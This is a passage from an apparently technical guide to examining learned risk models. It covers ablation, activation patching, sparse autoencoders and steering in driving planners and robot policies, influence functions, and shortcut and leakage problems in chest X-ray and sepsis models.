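Ablation replaces activations without copying values from a second run. Zero ablation sets the chosen activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Suppose one activation in the invented model is 5 on left turns and 3 on straight roads. Patching from the "straight on" run sets it to 3, a value the later layers have often received. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which they may never have received, so a change in the score could be due to the unusual value.

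Mean ablation keeps a feature closer to its normal values, but the replacement value depends on the dataset. If the feature averages 3 on straight roads and 5 on left turns, its mean is 3.5 when three quarters of the scenes are straight roads and 4.5 when three quarters are left turns. The mean can also be unrealistic, since the midpoint between left-turn and right-turn activations may not correspond to any manoeuvre.

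Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, zeroed one layer at a time in several robot policies. X-VLA failed every task whichever layer they zeroed, while SmolVLA still succeeded in 71.0% of attempts on one set of tasks, compared with 74.8% normally. X-VLA's failures show that it needs every layer, but don't explain what each layer contributes.

### Patching robot policies

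Grant and colleagues also patched activations at every step of a robot's run. On tasks where the scene alone doesn't reveal the goal, π0.5 succeeded in 90% of attempts with an instruction and 6% without one. When they withheld the instruction but copied in activations of the model's vision-language part from runs that had one, success rose to 80%. The patch therefore restored (80 − 6) / (90 − 6), or 88%, of the drop in success rate. Editing activations only at the instruction's positions also restored the choice of goal in four of five policies, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not.

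In another experiment, the team copied activations from one task into a run of a different task in a different scene. Excluding near-ties, π0.5's movements were closer to the copied task 99.6% of the time. For GR00T N1.5, the figure depended heavily on the measure. It was 57.0% when the researchers compared planned actions and 6.7% when they compared gripper velocity.

They repeated the π0.5 test on a real robot arm. With the patch, the arm carried out the copied task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With no patch or a random patch of equal size, it did so in 1 of 97 trials. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the patched arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials.

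Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy's movements are tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The patching result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the patch overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements, leaving little of the network to respond to the new scene. A patched robot might repeat a recorded motion even if it normally tracked objects well. Tests that move the objects without patching the activations are better evidence.

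### Sparse autoencoders

Patching a whole layer shows where the route instruction has its effect, but not what the network has computed from it. The layer might represent "turning left", "oncoming traffic is likely" or "slow down". Single activations are hard to interpret because networks seem to represent more features than they have units, with each feature spread over several units. Researchers call this superposition.

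A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, and z gives the strength of each feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each feature has a direction in activation space, stored in W_dec. Training minimises

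‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ z_i

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so most features are zero for any one input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features. Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out what each feature stands for.

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest and describing what they have in common. The name can be misleading if the feature also responds to other things. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a stricter rule. They listed possible names in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". For each pairing of a feature with a name, they treated the feature's activity as a prediction that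 the name was true and calculated precision and recall. They kept a name only if it still met minimum levels on new runs, including a precision of at least 0.9. On the robot policy OpenVLA, some names held even on a task left out of the whole process. Neurons, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the policy gave no names that passed.

Steering tests whether the model uses a feature. The investigator sets its strength to a chosen value and lets the run continue. The version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe adds back the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and the calculation reduces to

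x_new = x + (α − z_j) · d_j

where z_j is the feature's original strength, α is the new one, and d_j is its direction. Everything else in the layer stays the same.

Researchers can also use features instead of raw activations to map a circuit, the set of internal parts and connections that produces one behaviour. They connect a feature to an output if changing the feature changes the output enough.

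### Features behind collision and traffic-light scores

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, July 2026) applied these methods to two driving planners, GTRS and iPAD. GTRS compares many candidate paths, using separate outputs, called heads, to score each path for collisions, traffic lights, staying on the drivable area, progress and other qualities. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the heads so that they could trace each score to features.

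Removing every feature in turn and rerunning the planner would have taken too long. They first estimated each feature's effect on each head:

effect ≈ (∂f_h / ∂z_i) × (z_i − z̄_i)

Here f_h is the head's score and z̄_i is the feature's average strength over the dataset. For the strongest candidates, they then actually set the feature to its average and measured the change. They kept a connection if its effect exceeded a fixed fraction of the strongest effect on the same head.

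Several features responded to a car ahead, with varying sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. These features influenced every head. An effect on the collision and progress scores makes sense, and the influence on the collision heads grew substantially for paths that would hit the car ahead. But one of these features, number 58, also changed the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the planner learning to treat a close car ahead as a sign of a junction or traffic light, because they often occur together. This shortcut could mislead the planner when its car is first in line at a red light or stuck behind a parked van.

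The circuit doesn't show how much this matters in ordinary driving, because the researchers calculated the circuit from the ten scenes in which each feature was most active. The threshold was also relative, so a head's strongest connection would pass however small its effect was.

In iPAD, removing the rear camera left the features unchanged, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the planner's output back to that camera. They suspect that the planner could fit the training data without using the camera, and that other planners trained on the same data may not use it either. A safety case that listed the rear camera as protection during lane changes would be wrong for this planner.

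Motzkus and Bernhard also found that some heads are hard to explain because of how they are defined. The traffic-light head scores compliance, so it gives its maximum score when the scene contains no traffic light. A high score therefore reflects an absence of evidence for a violation, while most explanation methods search for active features. A planner that fails to detect a red light could also give the same high score as one facing an open road. They recommend studying the scenes with the lowest scores, and suggest that future heads score violations, with the score inverted afterwards.

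### Removing three features

The researchers then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. The researchers evaluated the modified planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives.

| Measure (higher is better) | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
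| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The improvement over the original planner is 0.069, not 0.096, because inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the planner's score from 0.524. Motzkus and Bernhard also trained other autoencoders, and one with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552 with no features removed. Some of the gain may therefore come from disturbing the planner's scores in a way that happened to help.

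Progress fell by 0.10, or about 16%. A planner that moves less has fewer chances to collide or leave the road, as the simulated policy that always chose "slow" showed. The overall score counts progress, so caution alone wouldn't necessarily raise it, but the removal may have made the planner more cautious without correcting any particular mistake.

Motzkus and Bernhard don't say whether they chose the three features on different scenes from those in the evaluation. If the scenes overlapped, the result is partly due to the selection. They also don't report what happens when three random features are removed, or explain what the three chosen features represent. The experiment shows that these features influence driving, but it isn't yet good evidence that the planner had a specific fault and that removing the features repaired it.

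### Image edits and braking

The planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (October 2026) combines its camera image, motion history and route instruction into a list of 384 numbers, which it uses to propose 50 paths. Researchers at Purdue University trained a sparse autoencoder on that list. The autoencoder has 384 features, at most 24 of which are active at once.

They first measured how much each input affects the features. They ran 9,000 images with three route instructions and two motion histories, one stationary and one at a steady 21 km/h, and calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

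| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Route and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The image alone accounts for about one seventh of the variation in the internal features, and about a third of the variation depends on the image in some way. This is much better than the 0.1% in the invented empty-road model, although that figure is for the risk score. The features could vary with the image in ways that never affect the planned path.

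The researchers also grouped features that tended to be active together. The groups recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was never given it. But the instruction is one of the planner's inputs, and no other single input caused more of the variation, so this result mainly confirms that the features preserve an obvious signal.

To test the link from image to action, the team used an image-editing model to make 615 edited road scenes, for instance by turning green lights red or adding stop signs and pedestrians. In one scene, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. The team recorded how each feature responded to an edit, then strengthened the feature in unedited scenes and measured the change in braking. If the planner brakes at red lights because of a feature, a red light should strengthen that feature, and strengthening it should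 increase braking.

The signs of the two effects matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing if positive and negative effects were equally common. The correlation between the effects was 0.172, so the response to an edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the steering effect. The study gives no margin of error for either figure and no comparison with random features. The researchers call the alignment moderate, but it is weak for an investigator who wants to know why a car braked.

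Imperfect edits may partly explain this. In one failed attempt to add a stop sign, the editor also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. But the team found a similar problem without editing scenes. For each of 270 features, they compared how the feature correlated with the planner's behaviour in ordinary scenes and how strengthening the feature changed that behaviour.

| Planner's output | Effects with the expected sign | Correlation across features |
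|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.686 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 |
| Curvature of the path | 40.3% | −0.289 |

For curvature, predictions of a feature's effect from ordinary driving data would be wrong more often than right. The higher correlations for displacement and braking suggest that these predictions are more accurate for features with large effects.

Single features could still have reliable effects. Strengthening feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. But this feature belongs to the group most active during fast driving on straight roads, so an investigator who named it after those scenes would probably have expected it to reduce braking.

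All these tests were open-loop. In real driving, braking would change the images that come next, which might strengthen or cancel the effect. The study can't show whether changing the features would prevent a collision or cause one.

### Steering robots in closed loop

Researchers have also steered robots in closed loop. According to *SteerAct* (2026), earlier studies found internal directions that control a robot's speed and direction of motion, and single features that steer its behaviour. *SteerAct* selects the feature whose activity over time best separates successful runs from failures, and uses that feature's past activity to adjust the steering during a run.

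Ahmed and colleagues steered OpenVLA in simulation using features they had named after directions of movement. For 12 of 14 named directions, holding one feature at a high value raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Holding other features at a comparable level, or steering along random directions in activation space, barely moved the arm. This is much stronger evidence than the driving results, though a direction of movement is simpler to control than a response to a hazard.

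On π0.5, the same method moved the arm the wrong way. Strengthening a feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, since activation directions found by ordinary probes had the same reversed effect. The feature still identifies the quantity that the policy acts on, but an engineer who strengthened a feature called "brake" to slow a car could make it accelerate.

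Grant and colleagues raise a more basic objection to steering single features. In these policies' training data, objects nearly always appear in their usual positions, so a feature that steers the arm towards a bowl might represent the bowl or the place where it normally stands. Steering alone can't show which, so the investigator also has to move the bowl.

Ahmed and colleagues also built a failure monitor from the named features. On π0.5 in simulation, its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used all the activations. A language model wrote diagnoses from the record of active features, but identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The researchers attributed this to the short list of names, which didn't distinguish some kinds of failure.

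### What an autoencoder leaves out

The features describe only the reconstruction x̂, so the explanation omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The missing part can matter even when overall reconstruction accuracy is high. Grant and colleagues trained autoencoders on π0.5 after averaging its activations over the 50 planned movements. The reconstructions captured over 95% of the variation, but putting them back into the policy reduced its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

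Motzkus and Bernhard's chosen autoencoder captured 99.5% of the variation but still lowered the driving score from 0.524 to about 0.497. Another captured 98.1% and lowered it to 0.418. Rare hazards are a particular worry, because if a child behind a parked car accounted for only 0.1% of the variation, an autoencoder could lose that information completely and still capture the other 99.9%.

A better design solves part of the problem. In a separate comparison, π0.5 succeeded 81% of the time when the autoencoder processed each planned movement separately, against 3% with averaging. For three other policies, adding the reconstruction error back into the network prevented the collapse that averaging had caused. This preserves the model's behaviour but may not explain it, because the error may contain the information that produced an unsupported risk score, and no feature describes that information.

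### Features that change between training runs

Training starts from random numbers, so two autoencoders trained on the same layer can find different features. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two on OpenVLA, 81% to 83% of the named features appeared in both, which is good agreement for this method. An investigator who blames an incident on one feature should still check that a second autoencoder also finds it.

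The size of the autoencoder also matters. Motzkus and Bernhard found that larger autoencoders tended to spread speed, acceleration and the driving command over several features, and suspected that larger autoencoders were more likely to memorise individual scenes. They chose 256 features as a compromise. A different size could have divided "car ahead" differently and produced a different circuit.

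Researchers disagree about how general the features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues judged most features in robot policies to be memorised, meaning they responded to a narrow set of runs. It classed at most one in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues reply that the earlier team averaged the activations of each camera frame into one list and named features by eye. Their own method processes each position separately and produced many names that held on new runs. The reply is convincing for grasping and movement, which occur in every run. It is less convincing for rare hazards, which would give a feature few chances to pass the naming test.

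### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders have often done worse than simpler methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests to a language model better than probes built on autoencoder features did, and it gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, tests how well different methods make a language model bring a chosen topic, such as baseball, into its answers. In its tests, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked much better.

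Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated steering with autoencoders because it used poorly labelled features. They matched features to user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts, discarded features that had little effect on the output, and chose a steering strength for each remaining feature. The autoencoders then performed almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. They add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since companies train language models to follow instructions. Prompting is not an option for a planner that takes no text prompt. But their improvement depended on labelled data, which could also be used to train a probe.

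The Purdue team ran such a comparison on its driving planner, training a small network to correct the planner's scores for its 50 proposed paths. The correction reduced the average path error by 3.44% with autoencoder features as input, 2.74% with the raw activations, and 2.86% with an encoder of the same size trained directly for the task. The features helped a little, but about 80% of the benefit was available without them. In Ahmed and colleagues' failure monitor, the named features similarly detected failures on π0.5 about as well as the full activations. In both cases the main advantage of the features is that people can name them.

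### Unnatural states and backup pathways

An internal intervention, like a blank image, can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. In the invented empty-road case, the patched run combines "straight on" activations in the middle layer with a "left" instruction that reaches the scoring stage by another path. No training example contained that contradiction, so it might partly account for the score of 0.20.

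In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, strengthening random features in π0.5 raised the share of steps in the direction under study from 36% to 48%, although those features had nothing to do with the direction. The named feature had a larger effect in the opposite direction, so the random-feature result does not explain it. Without a control, a steering effect of 12 percentage points would not have shown that the steered feature mattered. Making small changes, keeping features within their normal range and copying values from real runs all reduce the risk of such spurious effects.

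Removing a feature can also fail to reveal a cause if other features carry the same information. Grant and colleagues removed single features from robot policies and found no effect on success in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested, depending on the model and layer. They interpret this as a sign of redundancy, but some of those features may have been irrelevant, and removing one feature at a time can't distinguish the two explanations. In parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, by contrast, at least 40% of the removals in most layers lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. This shows that the features mattered, but not what they represented.

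Removing features in pairs would expose duplicated information, as removing the camera and lidar together does for sensors, but 384 features form 73,536 pairs. The gradient estimate that Motzkus and Bernhard used to shortlist candidates may miss duplicated features, because each has little effect while the other is active. Patching a whole layer first is therefore useful, because it replaces every copy of the route instruction in that layer at once. The investigator can then narrow the search to smaller groups of features.

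## Tracing the estimate to the training data

Patching and steering can show that a "left turn" feature raises the risk score, but not why training gave that feature so much weight. Left turns may really have been dangerous where the engineers recorded them. Annotators may have marked every left turn as dangerous out of caution, or the cars may have saved a recording only when the driver braked hard. Any of these causes could produce the same weights, and each needs a different fix.

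To tell them apart, the investigator needs the training data, which often only the manufacturer has. A sensible first step is to retrieve the training cases that activate the same feature and compare how often those with and without the suspected cue are labeled dangerous. The investigator can then estimate how much individual cases contributed to the score, and finally retrain the model on changed data and repeat the original test.

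### Retrieving cases and counting labels

The investigator runs every training case through the trained model, records how strong the feature is in each one, and sorts the cases by that strength. The list should include a random sample of cases where the feature is weaker, because the strongest few may share an incidental detail, such as being from the same street.

In the invented empty-road case, the feature is active in all 50 left turns in the training data and in none of the 100 straight drives.

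| Training cases | Labelled dangerous | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All left turns | 40 of 50 | 0.80 |
| Left turns with an empty view | 4 of 9 | 0.44 |
| Left turns with something in view | 36 of 41 | 0.88 |
| Straight drives | 12 of 100 | 0.12 |

The model's scores, 0.80 and 0.12, exactly match the rates for the two routes. The model learned each route's base rate and did not use the view, although the data contained some evidence that the view matters. If the view had no bearing on the labels, only about one dataset in a hundred would have that many safe turns among the nine.

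Training favours whatever reduces its error most. A common measure of error is log loss, the sum over all cases of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For the invented data it is:

- 96.8 with one average rate for all 150 cases
- 61.7 with one rate for each route
- 58.1 with one rate for each route and left turns also split by view

The route lowers the loss by 35.1, and adding the view lowers it by a further 3.6, about a tenth as much. A network can also read a route instruction far more easily than it can find traffic in an image, so training could end before the network had learned to use the view.

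The investigator has to compare cases that are otherwise similar. To test whether a painted arrow matters, for example, the investigator compares left turns with and without one. If every left turn in the data has an arrow, the investigator cannot separate the effect of the arrow from the effect of the turn without new cases.

### Four faults in training data

| Fault | What went wrong | Sign |
|---|---|---|
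| Faulty labels | The label does not match what happened | Labels change when new annotators apply a fixed criterion without knowing the suspected cue |
| Selective sampling | The labels are right, but cases entered the data at a rate that depended on the harm | Labels survive review, but unselected cases show a different rate of harm |
| Treatment effect | Somebody acted on the danger, which changed the outcome or left a visible trace | The cue predicts something different among cases where nobody acted |
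| Outcome leakage | An input records the harm, or somebody's recognition of it | Accuracy collapses without the data recorded after that moment |

Treatment can make a high-risk group look low-risk in the training data. For example, a pneumonia model rated asthma patients as lower-risk because they had received more intensive care.

For the invented junction, new annotators should review all 150 recordings with the route hidden as far as possible. They need a written criterion for danger, such as another road user coming within two seconds of a collision. If the number of left turns labeled dangerous falls from 40 to 10, the original labels were wrong.

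Testing the sampling requires drives that nobody selected, such as every left turn that a few cars made in one month, and a record of why each training clip was saved. If the 40 labels are correct but none of 50 unselected left turns is dangerous, the true rate is probably below 6%, and the sampling was at fault. The labels and the sampling can both be at fault, so both tests are needed. Some turns may also be labeled safe only because the recorded driver saw a hazard and waited, which is a treatment effect.

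### Estimating the influence of one case

The obvious way to measure a training case's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the scores. That takes one training run per case. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a cheaper estimate from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Applied to a risk score F for input x, it is

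change in F(x) from removing case z ≈ (1/n) · ∇F(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training cases, L(z) is the model's loss on case z, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. ∇L(z) is the pull of case z on the weights. When z is removed from the training data, H⁻¹ converts the missing pull into a shift of the weights, and ∇F(x) converts that shift into a change in the score.

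For a simple model that stores one rate per route, the formula is easy to check:

| Case removed | Estimated change in 0.80 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous left turn | −0.0040 | 39/49 − 0.80 = −0.0041 |
| One safe left turn | +0.0160 | 40/49 − 0.80 = +0.0163 |
| One straight drive | 0 | 0 |

A list sorted by size of influence would start with the ten safe turns, although the 40 dangerous ones keep the risk estimate high. The investigator therefore has to check whether each influence score is positive or negative, and sign conventions differ. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence, which is the reverse of the convention in the formula above.

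The same estimate works for other outputs. *CUPID* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) apply it to robot policies, replacing the risk score with a measure of how well the policy performs.

### Approximations and their errors

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody inverts it directly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three shortcuts. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar the gradients of the two cases are. TrackStar estimates curvature from correlations among compressed gradients. K-FAC breaks the Hessian into small factors for each layer and is, in theory, the most faithful of the three. Another family of methods, which includes MAGIC and SOURCE, works back through the training steps. These methods could give estimates closer to the effect of actually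 removing a training case, but they are hard to scale to many queries.

All three shortcuts assume, as the formula does, that training has reached a true minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neural networks rarely meet either condition, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard mathematical fixes change what the formula measures. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) likewise states that the convexity needed for accurate estimates is rare in large models. It is worth copying the paper's check, which is to retrain the model without each of the 30 cases with the highest estimates and compare the results with those estimates.

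Even retraining a network without a particular case is a noisy check of that case's influence, because the new network also differs from the original for unrelated reasons. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), researchers trained small networks to predict a property of concrete. Retrained models varied so much that the predicted and actual effects of removing one example were almost uncorrelated. The researchers found a signal only when they averaged over a very large number of training runs.

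Estimating the effect of removing a group of cases introduces a different error. If the investigator removes 20 of the 40 dangerous left turns, the actual rate becomes 20/30, or 0.67, but adding up 20 single-case estimates predicts 0.72. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a term for interactions between the removed cases, which brought estimates closer to the actual values in linear models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) instead adds up more accurate single-case estimates, but it is meant for models with many weights and would hardly change the 0.72.

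An influential case may also lack the property under investigation. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact removed. They compared the models to confirm that the removed sentences had taught the property, then checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property. The team cites earlier studies with less encouraging results. In one, TrackStar was worse than keyword search at finding sentences that state a given fact. In another, supporting documents appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. All of these studies used language models, so the figures apply only loosely to driving.

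An investigator can narrow the list of influential training cases by subtracting each case's influence on the score for a counterfactual input. At the invented junction, the investigator would calculate each case's influence on the score for "left" and subtract its influence on the score for "straight on" with the same image. This removes cases that raise every risk score. The investigator can then inspect the remaining cases, but only retraining can confirm their influence.

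### Retraining with different weights

Reweighting makes some training cases count more than others. In the invented data, engineers could make the route uninformative by counting each dangerous left turn as 0.034 of a case, which lowers the danger rate for left turns to 12%, the same as for straight drives. A sound estimator trained on the reweighted data would output about 0.03 for a left turn with an empty view and 0.20 with something in view. If the retrained model outputs 0.12 for both, it still isn't using its camera, so the route's base rate was only part of the problem.

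The 40 dangerous turns would then count as about 1.4 cases in total, so the result would depend heavily on the ten safe ones. Collecting more safe left turns is better if time allows. Engineers should also retrain several times from different random starting points. Before putting a model in a car, they should match the rate to real roads instead of to straight drives.

### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

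*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented a real version of the base-rate fault, with the hospital in place of the route. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

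Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on a combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the same set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Another network could identify the hospital in over 99.9% of images from the two main sites. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping it out would not have helped much, because on average the network could identify the hospital from nearly three quarters of the individual regions in an NIH image.

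To test whether the sampling caused the shortcut, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two main hospitals. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

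The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on hospitals in its training data. The decline in performance in Indiana is less certain, because the test set there included only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

Labels may also have contributed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other sites. Zech and colleagues also warn that a model trained on images of collapsed lungs could learn to recognise the chest tube that treats the condition. It might then miss the condition in new emergency department patients, who have no tube yet.

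DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme case, in which developers had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Counting labels within each source is useless here because every image from a source has the same label. Their own models, trained the same way on 408 positive images and over 112,000 negative ones, lost half their predictive performance on data from Spain. Swapping left-right markers between positive and negative images changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of equal size.

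The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models lost as much performance, and the loss remained with a stricter label that required visible signs of disease. Good results at a new hospital do not prove that a model is sound, because cues such as the patient's sex or position can carry over between hospitals.

Removing visible markers leaves subtler cues in place. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment, can act as shortcuts. *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* describes a more general remedy, which is to penalise a network during training for features that reveal an image's source. In the best case this raised the AUROC on unseen data by 0.13, more than masking everything outside the lungs did.

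These detectors are several years old, and newer systems may fail differently. In Lotfinia and colleagues' 2026 swap tests, some vision-language models barely used the X-ray, which points to shortcuts in the questions as well as the images. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* still lists accuracy based on the wrong cues as a major concern, and cites newer methods that use radiologists' eye movements or adjust for known confounders.

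### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were identified by the model and had not received timely antibiotics.

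Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested for leakage by moving the cut-off for which scores counted, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) puts the number of adults covered at 77,000. 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, gives an AUROC of 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47, no better than guessing, for scores from before the first signs of treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives 53% for scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Epic replied that other hospitals, with different workflows, had published positive effects on patients.

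The model used antibiotics as an input, which makes leakage plausible. But an earlier cut-off also makes prediction harder for any model, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher raises a separate objection to the labels, which is that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and these don't record precisely what happened or when.

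Epic released a second version in 2022 to address these concerns. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old model at every site. Moving the time cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on clinicians' suspicion. False alarms are still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

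The labels still depend on clinicians' suspicion, however. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that nobody suspected could not count as a miss. The label can also come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition. A model can therefore predict the label several hours ahead and still be too late to help.

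### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded human actions, and the model can mistake an effect of an action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can then predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for them.

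The car's motion history can mislead a model just as the dashboard light can. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which the same network learned with and without a record of the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out human driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
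| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted human driving better but drove worse, which is characteristic of causal confusion. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in interventions is the more reliable result. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this failure the copycat problem, and the ego-status shortcut in driving planners is closely related.

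A risk estimator could learn to treat slowing as a sign of danger if slowing goes with danger labels in the recordings. In an automated car, a high risk score causes slowing, which could then raise the next score. A single stray reading might therefore start braking that sustains itself. To test for this feedback, an investigator can replay the moment with the motion history changed to a steady speed, and then run the estimator in a closed-loop test.

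De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the versions drive or by asking an expert about situations in which they disagree. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ subsets. *Copycat* points out that the demonstrations used simplified environments with a deliberately added nuisance cue.

Causal confusion still affects newer models. *GABRIL* (2025) calls it a common problem in training neural networks and uses recordings of human gaze to steer training towards the relevant parts of the scene. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works in every training example. A demonstration with the bowl moved could expose this mistake, but more demonstrations with the same arrangement would not.

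## Risk models that can be read or formally checked

Engineers use probing, patching and data tracing to study networks that people can't read directly. They can avoid some of this work by choosing a model simple enough to read in full, or by keeping a network small enough for a program to prove properties of it. Both options restrict the model's inputs or its size, and researchers disagree about whether that restriction is acceptable in safety-critical systems.

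### Reading an additive model

An additive model gives each input its own risk curve and adds up the readings:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here p is the estimated probability of harm, β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk, and f_j is the curve for input *j*. The last sum covers a few pairs of inputs that matter in combination. Training can give a curve almost any shape, but an engineer can plot every term, as a line for one input or a heat map for a pair.

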